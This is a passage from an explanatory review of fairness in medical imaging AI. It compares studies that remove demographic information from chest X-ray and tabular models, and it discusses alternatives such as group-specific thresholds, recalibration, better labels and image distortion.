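| Labels changed to "healthy" | Annotation | Little benefit |

The first result may have occurred because a network that recognises the damaged group can learn a separate rule for its blurry images that fails on sharp ones. The result in the last row is harder to explain. Jones and Glocker had found that false "healthy" labels hurt a group most when networks could easily recognise it, so one might have expected hiding the group to help there too.

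Across the three kinds of damage combined, removing group information worked better the more easily networks could read the group. When the group was easiest to read, accuracy improved for the damaged group and held steady for the other, but when it was hardest to read, accuracy fell substantially for both. Jones and colleagues suggest that when the group is hard to read, its features may be more entangled with those of the disease. On this evidence, removal is better suited to chest X-rays than to retinal photographs, which reveal much less about a patient's sex.

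The experiment treats the original datasets as unbiased, which they almost certainly are not, and the damage is cruder than anything a real hospital would produce. Jones and colleagues also point out that checking whether removal has worked requires unbiased test data, and a developer who had such data could train on them instead.

### Seven tasks with half the cases missing

Accuracy is only half of the question, since developers usually remove demographic information to make errors more equal. Parikh and colleagues measured both on five tables of data about people or communities and on two chest X-ray tasks from CheXpert:

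- **Adult:** whether a person earns more than $50,000, for women and men.
- **Dutch:** whether a person in the Dutch census has a high-level occupation, for women and men.
- **Crime:** whether a US community has a high rate of violent crime, for communities with smaller and larger Black populations.
- **Credit:** whether a Taiwanese borrower defaults, for women and men.
- **COMPAS:** whether a defendant reoffends within two years, for White and Black defendants.
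- **Edema and enlarged heart:** whether a chest X-ray shows the condition, for women and men.

To make the groups differ more, they deleted half of the positive cases from the group with the lower prevalence, or from women in CheXpert. They did this in both the training and the test data, so the theorem applies and removing group information should not raise accuracy. To hide the group, they mainly used normalising flows, the technique Balunović's team had developed, because it worked better than the alternatives.

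Each cell of the table gives the result for ordinary training, then for marginal invariance, then for class-conditional invariance, averaged over three runs.

| Task (prevalence in the two groups) | AUROC | Gap in positive calls | Equalized-odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (6%, 31%) | 0.89, 0.79, 0.86 | 0.40, 0.04, 0.17 | 0.28, 0.40, 0.08 | 0.02, 0.23, 0.15 |
| Dutch (20%, 62%) | 0.90, 0.71, 0.89 | 0.30, 0.01, 0.27 | 0.05, 0.31, 0.03 | 0.22, 0.44, 0.23 |
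| Crime (15%, 69%) | 0.85, 0.67, 0.85 | 0.43, 0.05, 0.40 | 0.20, 0.28, 0.28 | 0.23, 0.55, 0.29 |
| Credit (12%, 25%) | 0.75, 0.68, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.01, 0.04 | 0.08, 0.14, 0.01 | 0.08, 0.11, 0.09 |
| COMPAS (24%, 54%) | 0.71, 0.64, 0.69 | 0.21, 0.02, 0.10 | 0.15, 0.11, 0.04 | 0.13, 0.24, 0.20 |
| Edema (21%, 31%) | 0.84, 0.83, 0.83 | 0.15, 0.01, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.01, 0.10, 0.07 |
| Enlarged heart (9%, 16%) | 0.85, 0.84, 0.84 | 0.13, 0.01, 0.04 | 0.09, 0.05, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.07, 0.05 |

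The equalized-odds gap measures how far apart the groups' error rates are. The calibration gap measures how much the groups differ in how far their average score is from their actual prevalence.

The harm is clearest in the Dutch data. Under marginal invariance, the model classified almost the same share of women and men as positive, as intended, but AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.71 and the equalized-odds gap grew from 0.05 to 0.31. The difference in positive predictive value between women and men grew from 27 to 63 percentage points. Class-conditional invariance barely reduced performance on the same data and slightly narrowed the equalized-odds gap.

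Probes on the Dutch representations show why the groups were treated so differently. After marginal removal, a probe trained on everyone could barely guess a person's sex (AUROC 0.52). Among people with the same recorded occupation level, it reached 0.79, slightly higher than before the removal. The network had made the overall distributions match by giving women and men with the same label different representations, as marginal invariance requires when prevalence differs. Across all 2,040 evaluations on the tabular data, no model's combined error rate fell below the theoretical minimum.

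Enforcing invariance on the scores rather than the representation also did damage. When Parikh and colleagues matched the distribution of the Dutch scores, AUROC fell less, to 0.81, but the equalized-odds gap (0.26) and the calibration gap (0.44) were about as bad. They also tried Kina and Petersen's weaker penalty, which only matches average scores among people with the same outcome. The averages moved closer together, but the equalized-odds gap stayed at 0.05 to 0.08, no better than with ordinary training, and the calibration gap rose to 0.41 at the strongest setting.

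Parikh and colleagues found that under marginal invariance, the equalized-odds gap grew on four of seven tasks and shrank on the other three, COMPAS and both chest X-ray tasks. They nevertheless write as though marginal invariance generally makes error rates less equal.

The tabular results also depend on the threshold, which the table sets to balance sensitivity against false positives. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, marginal invariance had a smaller equalized-odds gap than ordinary training on four of the five tabular datasets, for example 0.06 against 0.39 on Adult. On Adult, Credit and COMPAS, the gap was smaller because the invariant models classified few people as positive, which shrinks every gap. The invariant model was still clearly worse only on the Dutch data, at 0.22 against 0.06.

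### The chest X-ray results are milder

The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to medical imaging. Marginal invariance lowered AUROC by only 0.01 and roughly halved the equalized-odds gap, but it worsened calibration. The invariant edema model overestimated women's average risk by about 7 percentage points and underestimated men's by about 3, whereas the ordinary model was within about 1 point for both sexes.

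Prevalence differed by 10 points for edema and 42 for the Dutch census, so the invariant edema model had much less to equalise. This probably accounts for some of the contrast with the Dutch data. But prevalence differed by only 13 points in the credit data, and AUROC still fell by 0.07 there. An X-ray may contain more signs of disease unrelated to sex than a five-column table contains signs of default.

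The results for edema at different strengths of marginal removal are more informative than the comparison of extremes:

| Strength of removal | AUROC | Gap in positive calls | Equalized-odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.839 | 0.147 | 0.102 | 0.013 |
| Weak | 0.835 | 0.132 | 0.088 | 0.018 |
| Medium | 0.835 | 0.070 | 0.019 | 0.062 |
| Strong | 0.830 | 0.009 | 0.048 | 0.101 |

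The equalized-odds gap nearly closed at medium strength and widened again with stronger removal. The results for an enlarged heart followed the same pattern (0.092, 0.070, 0.010 and 0.051). The arithmetic behind Smola and Smola's limit may explain this. When error rates are equal across groups, the gap in positive calls must equal the gap in prevalence times the difference between sensitivity and the false positive rate.

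For edema, the class-conditional model had almost equal error rates and a gap of 0.05 between the sexes in positive calls. The ordinary model had a gap three times as large. It could identify sex from the image almost perfectly, so it could apply each sex's own prevalence, which kept it calibrated but made its error rates unequal. Moderate removal of sex information reduced the gap to about the level required for equal error rates. Strong removal reduced it further, which presumably made the error rates unequal in the opposite direction.

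The same reasoning fits the Dutch data, where a probe could predict sex from the ordinary model with an AUROC of only 0.77. That model could not fully apply the separate prevalences, so it was poorly calibrated by sex. But its error rates were already nearly equal, so removal could do little to equalize them further. The reasoning does not fit Adult, where the ordinary model was well calibrated and had a large equalized-odds gap, but no strength of marginal removal narrowed the gap.

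The results only partly support the claim that invariance is "neither *desirable* nor *sufficient*". It was not sufficient, since calibration got worse in all seven tasks. But a hospital that cares most about equal error rates could reasonably prefer the marginally invariant edema model to the ordinary one, so "not desirable" is too strong if it means that removing demographic information always creates new unfairness. The claim holds up better as advice about which target to choose. On both X-ray tasks, class-conditional invariance gave smaller equalized-odds and calibration gaps than marginal invariance at the same AUROC, and the paper finds no reason to prefer the marginal kind. It favours reducing the excess demographic information in ordinary models over trying to remove all of it.

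### No method removed the information completely

None of these models was exactly invariant. Probes could still predict the group from the marginally invariant representations of the tabular data with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.58, and sex from the chest X-ray representations with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.64, down from 0.98. The tables therefore show the effect of removing most of the information about group.

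More popular methods removed far less demographic information. In the CheXpert experiments, sex could still be predicted with an AUROC of about 0.95 after adversarial training, although the team tried eight strengths. The equalized-odds gap for edema still fell to 0.03, against 0.10 for ordinary training, and the model's AUROC was no lower. A smaller gap is therefore not proof of invariance. Parikh and colleagues suspect that in many earlier successes, too, training made the model fairer without hiding the group, but they leave open why this works.

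A broader exploration on edema covered 51 configurations, with only one random start each. A few brought the prediction of sex close to chance. One family of methods did so with an edema AUROC of 0.75 to 0.76, compared with 0.84 for ordinary training. Another, which penalises differences between the groups' distributions, came close while lowering edema AUROC by 0.02 to 0.04. After LEACE, which erases information that linear probes can use, nonlinear probes still predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.96. Compressing the representation without any demographic objective reduced that figure to between 0.55 and 0.80 and barely affected diagnostic performance, which supports the idea that ordinary networks carry much group information that diagnosis does not require. One configuration passed every invariance test by giving all patients the same output.

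### Models tested at new hospitals

Parikh's chest X-ray experiments used data from one hospital. The best evidence for removing demographic information comes from *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, a larger study by the MIT team that found the link between encoding that information and unequal accuracy. The study tested models on data from other hospitals.

The team trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, one for each combination of four findings, four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex combined with race), six training methods, twelve settings and three random seeds. Two of the methods were adversarial, and others gave more weight to patients from groups with few images or poor results. The team compared groups by how often the models missed disease, a rate that differed by up to 30 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over.

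The more strongly these models encoded an attribute, the larger their gaps tended to be. The correlation was 0.82 for age and the label "no finding", 0.71 for race and pleural effusion, and 0.59 for sex and a collapsed lung.

Within MIMIC-CXR, the fairness methods could close the gaps. Ordinary models missed an enlarged heart at rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. Adversarial training and one of the weighting methods closed this gap at a similar AUROC. As in Parikh's results, the models with the smallest gaps were worse calibrated by group. For "no finding", the correlation between the gap in missed disease and the gap in calibration was −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race. The fairer models also did worse on two other accuracy measures that depend on how rare a finding is.

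The team then tested the models on five collections from other hospitals, in California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Models that ranked patients well in Boston generally did so elsewhere, but models that were fair in Boston were often unfair elsewhere. In five of the 16 combinations of finding and attribute, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps at the other hospitals. The correlation between the gaps in Boston and those elsewhere was 0.98 for pleural effusion and age, but −0.50 for a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race. One model, trained in California to recognise healthy X-rays, wrongly called ill men and ill women healthy equally often there. In Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

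A developer with data from only one hospital must choose a model before seeing data from any others. The team compared several rules for making that choice, considering only models with an AUROC close to the best. Choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital worked poorly. Choosing the model in which a probe found the least information about the patient's group gave smaller gaps at the new hospitals, on average over 42 combinations of hospital, finding and attribute. Of the six training methods, an adversarial one gave the smallest average gap.

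This supports removal, and it does not contradict the theorem because new hospitals differ from the one that supplied the training data. However, the paper's tiny p-values overstate the certainty of these differences because they come from comparing 1,000 resamplings of the same results. Only one of the five outside collections records race, so the evidence on race is more limited than the evidence on age and sex. In Parikh's experiments, sex also remained easy to decode after adversarial training, so the benefit at new hospitals may not come from hiding the group. The rule based on probes avoids this objection because it selects models by how little group information they encode, whatever method produced them. It remains a reasonable rule for a developer who cannot test elsewhere.

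### Erasing age and finding more disease in younger patients

Askari and Golnari more recently reached a similar result with a much simpler technique. They used LEACE to erase age, sex and race together from frozen foundation models' representations of 15,000 CheXpert patients, then trained small networks on the result to detect disease. They were mainly studying privacy, and found that erasing demographics did not make it harder to work out whose images had been in the training data.

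Enforcing invariance changed who went undiagnosed. The underdiagnosis rate here is the share of X-rays with disease that a model labels "no finding", and the gap is the difference between an age group's rate and the rate in the largest age group.

| Group and foundation model | Gap before erasure | Gap after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40, BiomedCLIP | 0.167 | 0.054 |
| Under 40, RAD-DINO | 0.136 | 0.101 |
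| 40 to 60, BiomedCLIP | 0.086 | 0.035 |
| 40 to 60, RAD-DINO | 0.069 | 0.051 |
| 80 and over, BiomedCLIP | −0.027 | 0.035 |

Enforcing invariance lowered AUROC by about 0.02 for BiomedCLIP and 0.01 for RAD-DINO. Results for patients under 40 improved in all three random starts with BiomedCLIP, and the confidence intervals for the improvement excluded zero for both models. A large gap shrank by two-thirds for one model and about a quarter for the other, which is a substantial benefit for ill young people whom the model would otherwise have called healthy.

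In the last row, the gap reversed, as BiomedCLIP went from missing slightly less disease in the oldest patients to missing slightly more. The gap between Black and White patients narrowed from 0.095 to 0.044 with BiomedCLIP, though this could be chance, and the gap hardly changed with RAD-DINO. As in Parikh's experiments, the erasure was incomplete. A small neural network could still predict sex from RAD-DINO's representations with an AUROC of 0.994. Askari and Golnari also fitted the erasure on all the patients, including those in the test set, which a hospital could not do for patients it has not yet seen. They did not apply the erasure to their second dataset, and they report neither calibration nor false alarms among healthy patients.

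### Levelling down

A gap between groups can also close because a model gets worse. If a model finds 90% of the disease in group 1 of the example cohort and 80% in group 2, and a developer retrains it until it finds 78% in both, it misses 24 more diseased patients in group 1 and one more in group 2. A team including Dominik Zietlow showed this effect, known as levelling down, in image classifiers in 2022, and Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell criticised it in 2023.

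Jones and colleagues cite two benchmarks of medical imaging models from this period that found much the same, one by Haoran Zhang and colleagues on chest X-rays in 2022 and MEDFAIR, a 2023 comparison across several kinds of medical image. In both, methods that removed demographic information did no better than ordinary training, and Jones and colleagues describe these methods as having made performance worse for all groups. Both benchmarks drew their test images from the same datasets as their training images, so the theorem gives a reason for the poor results. MEDFAIR also found no meaningful difference between the removal methods.

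In *Hybrid Vision-Transformer—GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, Solomon, Alsahag and Mohammadi Ziabari (2026) edited X-rays to look neither male nor female, or neither old nor young, and then trained a diagnostic model on the edited images. They used the NIH collection for both training and testing. The average AUROC over 15 labels fell from 0.802 to 0.776 after they neutralised sex and to 0.762 after they neutralised age. The AUROC for the worst-served group also fell, from 0.760 to 0.746 for sex and from 0.731 to 0.698 for age. The difference between the best-served and worst-served groups hardly changed, and another network could still recognise sex from the edited images with an AUROC of 0.83. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the method as reducing leakage "without sacrificing clinical utility".

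The same study contains an extreme example of levelling down. For comparison, Solomon and colleagues retrained an older version of the image editor. The diagnostic model trained on its images performed at chance, with AUROCs of 0.49 and 0.50, but it had the smallest gaps between age groups and between the sexes of any method tested, so a ranking by gap alone would have put it first. The run had probably gone wrong, because the editor had left sex and age almost fully recognisable.

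*Stride-Net* reports gains instead. On MIMIC-CXR, its accuracy was 80.5%, against 77.2% for an ordinary network of the same type. The ratio of the lowest to the highest sensitivity among racial groups improved from 0.77 to 0.87, though the same ratio for accuracy fell slightly, from 0.94 to 0.92. The system combines an adversary with a mechanism that selects relevant image patches and another that links those patches to disease names. The link to disease names alone accounted for about a third of the accuracy gain. The paper tests the other two parts only in combination, so the adversary's own contribution is unknown. The other parts are a more likely source of the gain, because the test images came from the same collections as the training data, where hiding the group should not raise accuracy unless the ordinary network was learning poorly. The paper also gives no probe results, so it is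 unclear whether the system hides race at all.

### Why the results seem to conflict

A single change in the scores can produce most of the findings above. Suppose that disease is rarer in young patients, and an ordinary model can estimate age from the image. It lowers the score of every young patient and raises that of every old one. If a developer removes age, those adjustments disappear, and four things happen:

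- The ranking of patients within each age group stays roughly the same, so the AUROC of each group barely changes.
- Young patients' scores rise, so the model misses fewer ill ones at a shared threshold and gives more false alarms to healthy ones. Old patients' scores fall, with the reverse effect.
- The AUROC for all patients together falls a little, because age no longer helps to rank the old above the young.
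- The scores no longer match how common the disease is in each age group, so calibration by group gets worse.

Researchers who compare AUROC between groups will conclude that removing demographic information does nothing, as Kim's team did when they removed race from foundation models. Those who count missed disease at a shared threshold will conclude that removal works, as Askari and Golnari did, and those who check calibration will find harm. Removal can overshoot only a little when prevalence differs slightly between groups, as with the chest X-rays, but it could overshoot much further in the Dutch census, where the difference was larger.

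Worse calibration on the test data is not always a real harm. In the edema results, the difference in prevalence was artificial. Reversing the deletion by arithmetic gives an edema rate of about 34% for women's X-rays in the original test data, compared with 31% for men's. The ordinary model looked well calibrated, but it had learned that edema is much rarer in women and would underestimate their risk at a hospital with the original mix of patients. The invariant model's scores for women would probably be closer to the truth there, although its scores for men would be further off. Parikh and colleagues did not test this. The closest test was Jones's set of runs with deleted cases and an unaltered test set, in which hiding the group brought little benefit.

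## Other ways to reduce unfair errors

Removing demographic information helps only if the model's use of that information makes its errors unequal. Often the cause is something else. The model may have been trained on too few images from a group, or on images labeled with wrong diagnoses. It may rank a group's patients well but score them all too high, or staff may have taken that group's images differently. The remedies for these problems differ in whether the software needs the patient's group for each prediction, which matters a great deal to a hospital.

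| Cause of the unequal errors | Remedy | Does a prediction require the patient's group? |
|---|---|---|
| Too few images of a group, or uninformative ones | More images, or another kind of measurement | No |
| Wrong labels | New labels from a better source | No |
| Scores too high or too low in one group | Thresholds or recalibration by group | Yes |
| Images taken differently | Thresholds by view, or distorted training images | No |
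| More demographic information in the representation than diagnosis requires | A mild penalty during training | No |
| An attribute that matters but does not show in the image | The recorded attribute as an input | Yes |

### More images or better ones

Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, divide a model's error in a group into three parts. Imagine that a developer trains the same network many times, each time on a new sample of patients, and then looks at its predictions for one group:

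expected squared error = bias² + variance + irreducible error

Bias is the distance between the network's average prediction and the best possible one. Variance is how much its predictions vary from one training run to the next. Irreducible error is the error that would remain with unlimited data and an ideal network, because the image does not fully determine the diagnosis. More images of a group can reduce bias and variance for that group, but not irreducible error.

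This helps explain why adding images of a neglected group has had mixed results. Larrazabal and colleagues found in 2020 that chest X-ray networks did better on each sex when the training data contained more of its images. When Lee and colleagues trained networks to outline the heart on MRI scans, accuracy for a racial group rose with its share of the training data, but accuracy for men and women did not. In Petersen's own work on Alzheimer's disease and brain scans, replacing some of the men in the training data with women slightly improved the results for both sexes. That can happen if the disease looks much the same in both groups but one group's scans are noisier, so the network learns more from the other group's scans.

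A developer can find out whether more images would probably help by training on, say, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 images of the group and tracking its accuracy. If accuracy is still rising at 2,000, collecting more images is worthwhile. If it has levelled off below the other group's accuracy, the developer needs a more flexible network, better labels or a different measurement. Raumanns's skin lesion results look like an example of the second case, since accuracy was highest for younger patients whatever the mix of the training data.

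Rebalancing existing data is cheaper than collecting more, but it can mean discarding useful cases. Suppose group 2 in the example cohort had only 100 patients. Matching the groups in size would mean discarding 900 of the 1,000 patients in group 1, including about 180 of the 200 with the disease. Training a separate model for each group avoids this, but group 2's model would have to learn the disease from five cases, and the hospital would have to know which model to use for each patient. Methods that give more weight to poorly served groups keep all the data, but according to Petersen and colleagues, they have had limited success in medicine and have often levelled performance down.

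When groups differ in irreducible error, only new information about the patients will close the gap. For instance, ultrasound images of obese patients are often of lower quality, and collecting more such images will not make them clearer. A hospital could offer a second test to the patients whose images leave the most doubt, which takes time and money but does not make the model worse for anyone else. Better labels can also add information. Daneshjou and colleagues greatly reduced the differences in accuracy between skin colours by further training dermatology models on images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses.

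### Correcting the labels

The effect of label errors depends on whether they are random. If labelling software mislabels a random 5% of a group's X-rays, a network can still learn the right rule given enough images. However, its measured accuracy on the test data will be too low, because some of its correct answers will count as errors. Earlier work on standard chest X-ray datasets found the most label errors in the oldest patients, so part of the performance gap between old and young patients in those datasets may come from errors in the test labels.

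Systematic labeling mistakes are worse. If doctors tend to overlook a disease in women, the network learns to overlook it too, and it will appear to do well if the test labels contain the same mistakes. When Jones and colleagues simulated this kind of underdiagnosis, hiding patients' demographic group from the network brought little benefit, so the labels themselves have to change.

The most direct method is for specialists to re-examine a sample. Suppose that 100 people in group 2 have the disease but only 50 are recorded as having it, so 50 of the 950 patients recorded as healthy are ill. A radiologist who rereads the images of 100 of those 950 patients, chosen at random, should find about five missed cases, and the chance of finding none is less than 1 in 200. This is enough to reveal a serious problem, though not to measure it precisely. It works only if a radiologist can see the disease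 on the image. Otherwise the check needs a biopsy, a CT scan or the patient's later medical history.

Sometimes the developer has trained the model to predict the wrong thing. Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that a commercial program for estimating patients' health needs had been trained to predict their health care costs. Racial groups differed in their access to care, so costs were a biased measure of need and made the program biased too. The remedy was to predict a better measure of health.

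Algorithms can also estimate which labels are wrong, but they rely on an assumption about how the errors arose, which the data cannot confirm. A group with fewer recorded cases may be healthier, or its doctors may be missing more disease. If the group is healthier, an algorithm built to correct for missed disease would add false diagnoses to its records.

### Setting a threshold for each group

Better data may not remove gaps caused by a shared decision threshold. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) found such gaps between racial groups even in models whose backbones they had pretrained on race-balanced data.

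A shared threshold requires stronger evidence from the image in the group with less disease. In the example cohort, the odds of disease before anyone looks at the image are 200 to 800 (0.25) in group 1 and 50 to 950 (about 0.053) in group 2. If the scores are calibrated within each group, a score of 0.5 means even odds. To reach a threshold of 0.5, the image must raise the odds fourfold for a patient in group 1 and 19-fold for a patient in group 2, so a larger share of the diseased patients in group 2 will score below the threshold.

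The hospital could instead require the same strength of evidence for every patient, a likelihood ratio of 4. For group 2, this gives odds of 4 × 0.053 = 0.21, or a threshold of 0.17. If diseased patients look alike in both groups, and healthy patients do too, thresholds of 0.5 for group 1 and 0.17 for group 2 produce the same sensitivity and false positive rate in both. The developer does not have to retrain the model, and the hospital can change the thresholds whenever its patient population changes.

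Separate thresholds can give people with the same risk different results. With a threshold of 0.5 in group 1 and 0.17 in group 2, a patient in group 2 with a 20% risk gets a positive call and a patient in group 1 with a 45% risk does not. A threshold of *t* makes sense if a missed case is (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is 1 at a threshold of 0.5 and nearly 5 at 0.17, so the hospital is acting as if a missed case were nearly five times as serious in group 2, relative to a false alarm, as in group 1. This is hard to defend if the scores are accurate. But if the scores in group 2 are too low because the training labels missed cases, a lower threshold corrects for that error.

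Before it changes the thresholds, the hospital needs to check whether the scores match the true risk in each group, and correct them if they do not. If the scores already match, the error rates differ because prevalence differs, and equalising them is a value judgement.

Thresholds for small groups are also unreliable. If the model finds 90% of the 50 diseased patients in group 2, the true sensitivity could easily be eight points higher or lower, and a threshold chosen to match group 1 would partly fit noise. The problem gets worse if the hospital wants thresholds for combinations of age, sex and race. Even in Lotfinia's large chest X-ray test sets, only 552 patients were recorded as Hispanic or Latino, all at one hospital. Changing a threshold also cannot fix a model's poor ranking of a group's patients, since it only trades missed cases for false alarms.

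### Recalibrating the scores

Recalibration changes the scores instead of the threshold. Kina and Petersen use a standard formula for converting a score *r* that is right at one prevalence, π₁, into the score that would be right at another, π₂:

new score = (π₂/π₁) · r / [ (π₂/π₁) · r + ((1 − π₂)/(1 − π₁)) · (1 − r) ]

The formula keeps the evidence from the image and replaces the starting odds. In the example cohort, a positive result gives a score of 0.69 in group 1, where prevalence is 20%. For the same result in group 2, where prevalence is 5%, the formula multiplies 0.69 by 0.05/0.20 to get 0.173, and 0.31 by 0.95/0.80 to get 0.368. The new score is 0.173/(0.173 + 0.368) = 0.32, which is correct for group 2.

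The formula assumes that only the prevalence differs. If the disease also looks different in the second group or at the new hospital, the converted score will be wrong.

Developers can use the formula to move each group's scores to the prevalence that the hospital sees in that group, which preserves a real difference in risk. Kina and Petersen instead propose using it to convert every group to the same prevalence, which erases the difference. The choice of common prevalence doesn't affect how the model ranks patients, because changing it multiplies everybody's odds by the same number.

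They tested the proposal on chest drains. They used CheXpert to build training data in which 75% of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and 75% of the others did not. They then tested an ordinary network on two kinds of comparison. In the aligned cases, the ill patients had drains and the healthy ones did not, so the drain was a reliable clue. In the misaligned cases, the reverse was true.

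The network scored an AUROC of 0.995 on the aligned cases and 0.23 on the misaligned ones. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means the network usually ranked a healthy patient with a drain above an ill patient without one. Kina and Petersen then recalibrated the scores of this network and two frozen foundation models separately for patients with and without drains, as if the disease were equally common in both groups.

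| Model | Aligned cases, before and after | Misaligned cases, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on CheXpert | 0.995, 0.73 | 0.23, 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP (foundation model) | 0.89, 0.76 | 0.57, 0.87 |
| MedImageInsight (foundation model) | 0.90, 0.73 | 0.64, 0.89 |

Recalibration of this kind normally keeps the order of patients within each group and only shifts one group's scores relative to the other's. The improvement on misaligned cases therefore shows that the ordinary network had learned some real signs of a collapsed lung, but its last layer gave more weight to the drain. Performance on aligned cases fell sharply, though much of the original 0.995 came from detecting drains. After the correction, both foundation models did better on misaligned cases than on aligned ones, which suggests that it went too far and the models had begun to treat a drain as evidence against a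 collapsed lung.

The experiment concerned a treatment artefact, not demographics. Patients get a drain because of the diagnosis, so a model should not treat it as a prior risk factor, whereas age can be a real one. The evidence is also limited, because the test set had 100 images and most of the drain labels came from another network, which had an AUROC of 0.84 on a check of 60 images.

The method also requires each patient's group at prediction time, so a person or other software must record whether the patient has a drain. Kina and Petersen's training penalty on average scores needs drain labels only during training. On MedImageInsight it reached 0.77 on aligned cases and 0.89 on misaligned ones, slightly better overall than recalibration. On a second dataset, recalibrating an ordinary network worked best.

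### Images taken in different ways

A model can make unequal errors across patient groups because staff image the groups differently, even if it has learned nothing about the groups themselves. Suppose a chest X-ray model finds 90% of disease on images taken at the bedside and 70% on images of standing patients. If 80% of the ill patients in one group have bedside images but only 30% in another, the model will find 86% of the disease in the first group and 76% in the second.

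Hospitals can also set a separate threshold for each view. If a hospital lowers the threshold for standing patients until the model finds 90% of disease in their images, sensitivity will be 90% in both groups, but there will be more false alarms among standing patients. The software needs to know only how staff took the image, which scanners often record, and not the patient's race or sex.

William Lotter tried this on chest X-rays in 2024 and, according to Lotfinia and colleagues, reduced a gap between racial groups in missed disease. According to *RadDiff*, his explanation is that differences in how images are acquired make patients of some races look less abnormal than they are. *RadDiff* reports a similar pattern in its own network, which was trained on 15,000 chest X-rays to recognise race. The network's mistakes and cues suggested that Asian patients looked healthier than White patients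 for reasons unrelated to anatomy. *RadDiff* suggests that hospitals standardise how they take images, which would deal with the problem before the images reach any model.

If racial groups' scores also differ among patients X-rayed in the same position, using a separate threshold for each view does not remove that difference. The view can also indicate how sick a patient is, since staff tend to X-ray the sickest patients in bed, and separate thresholds change how the model responds to that information.

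Another approach is to distort the training images. Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, trained networks on chest X-rays that they had randomly rotated by up to 90 degrees, slanted, shrunk and bent with a fisheye effect. They reasoned that a network can exploit a demographic clue less easily if the clue's position and shape keep changing. They used 194,359 images of 44,953 patients from MIMIC-CXR and measured the average gap between groups over ten findings.

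| Measure | Training images | Race | Age | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in error rate | Original | 0.055 | 0.208 | 0.027 |
| Gap in error rate | Distorted | 0.052 | 0.179 | 0.021 |
| Gap in AUROC | Original | 0.040 | 0.114 | 0.010 |
| Gap in AUROC | Distorted | 0.035 | 0.125 | 0.014 |

The error-rate gaps fell by 5% for race, 14% for age and 22% for sex, but the confidence intervals are wide and overlap almost completely. For race, the interval was 0.010 to 0.100 before and 0.007 to 0.097 after. The gaps in AUROC grew slightly for age and sex. The average AUROC for the findings fell from 0.744 to 0.724.

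The method also probably did not work by hiding demographics. When the team trained networks to recognise the group from distorted images, the AUROC for identifying Black patients dropped from 0.95 to 0.83, but for sex it stayed at 0.99. Yet the gap between the sexes shrank proportionally more than the gap between racial groups. Either the distortions help in some other way, such as by discouraging the network from memorising details, or the differences are noise. In a smaller experiment with brain scans, distortion cut the error-rate gap between older and younger patients from 0.273 to 0.128, but the test set had only 243 scans.

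The method is convenient because it does not require anyone's recorded race, sex or age, even in training. A hospital that cannot retrain a model could also distort each new image in twelve ways and average the twelve scores. Wang and colleagues tried this with an ordinary network, and the error-rate gap between racial groups fell from 0.055 to 0.047, again with wide intervals. Distorting images takes few resources, so it is reasonable to try, but nobody should rely on it to fix a serious gap.

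### Limiting what the model encodes

Ordinary networks encode far more demographic information than diagnosis requires, and a developer can reduce the excess without trying to remove it all. In the edema experiment by Parikh and colleagues, medium-strength removal nearly closed the equalized-odds gap with almost no loss in AUROC.

The practical difficulty is choosing the strength. A developer can train the model at several settings and compare the results on data not used in training. If the aim is equal error rates, the target is a gap in positive calls that depends on the groups' prevalences and the model's accuracy. For a model as accurate as the example test, that gap is 12 percentage points. If the gap is much larger, the model is relying on the group more than equal error rates allow. A much smaller gap means the strength is too high, and the model will start to favour the other group.

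This approach needs recorded groups and reliable diagnoses for the training and validation patients, but it does not need a patient's group at prediction time. Each disease must also be as common in the validation data as it is at the hospital, because the stopping point depends on prevalence. The penalty worsens calibration by group, and correcting that would require each patient's group at prediction time.

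A class-conditional penalty is the safer choice when prevalence differs between groups. Parikh and colleagues warn that it can still narrow the gap by making some groups' results worse, so the developer should check each group's results at each penalty strength as well as the gap between them.

### Giving the model the patient's recorded group

Group thresholds and group recalibration use demographics after the model has produced a score. FairREAD also uses them inside the model. It removes demographic information from the image representation, adds the recorded attributes back as a separate input, and then sets a threshold for each subgroup. The separate input gives developers more control over how the model uses demographics. They can change the recorded sex from "female" to "male", keep the image the same, and see how the score changes. In an ordinary network, the effect of sex is hard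 to isolate because information about it is spread through the representation.

That control depends on how completely the removal step works. Most methods leave much of the information in place, and if the model can still infer sex from the image, it has two sources of information about sex and the developer controls only one. FairREAD also combines several remedies, so readers cannot tell from its overall result how much each contributes. Subgroup thresholds alone can equalise error rates at the chosen operating point, so a useful test of FairREAD would compare it with an ordinary network that has the same thresholds.

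Every method that uses a patient's recorded group depends on how reliable that record is. Lotfinia et al. had to assign each MIMIC-CXR patient the race that appeared most often across their hospital admissions, because recorded race can differ between admissions. With race-specific thresholds, such a difference could change the result for the same X-ray from positive to negative. Patients with no recorded race, or one outside the main categories, need a separate rule.

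The ethical argument for using demographic information openly is that models often use it in hidden ways otherwise. A network that recognises sex from a chest X-ray almost perfectly can apply a different rule to women even if nobody tells it who is a woman. Doctors can at least read, challenge and repeal an explicit rule. The race factor in the kidney formula was a bad rule, but critics could identify it and organisations could remove it because it was printed in the equation.

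The argument is much stronger for some attributes than for others. Age has a direct biological link to many diseases, and few patients would object to a doctor considering it. Sex is similar where organ size or hormones matter. Recorded race usually stands in for something else, such as income, ancestry, exposure to pollution or the scanner at the local clinic, and a rule based on it will be wrong for many of the people it covers. The kidney and lung formulas show that such a rule can keep patients from care while appearing scientifically sound. Developers should prefer a more direct measurement where one exists, and should use race only with evidence that doing so benefits the patients concerned.

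### The law on demographic inputs

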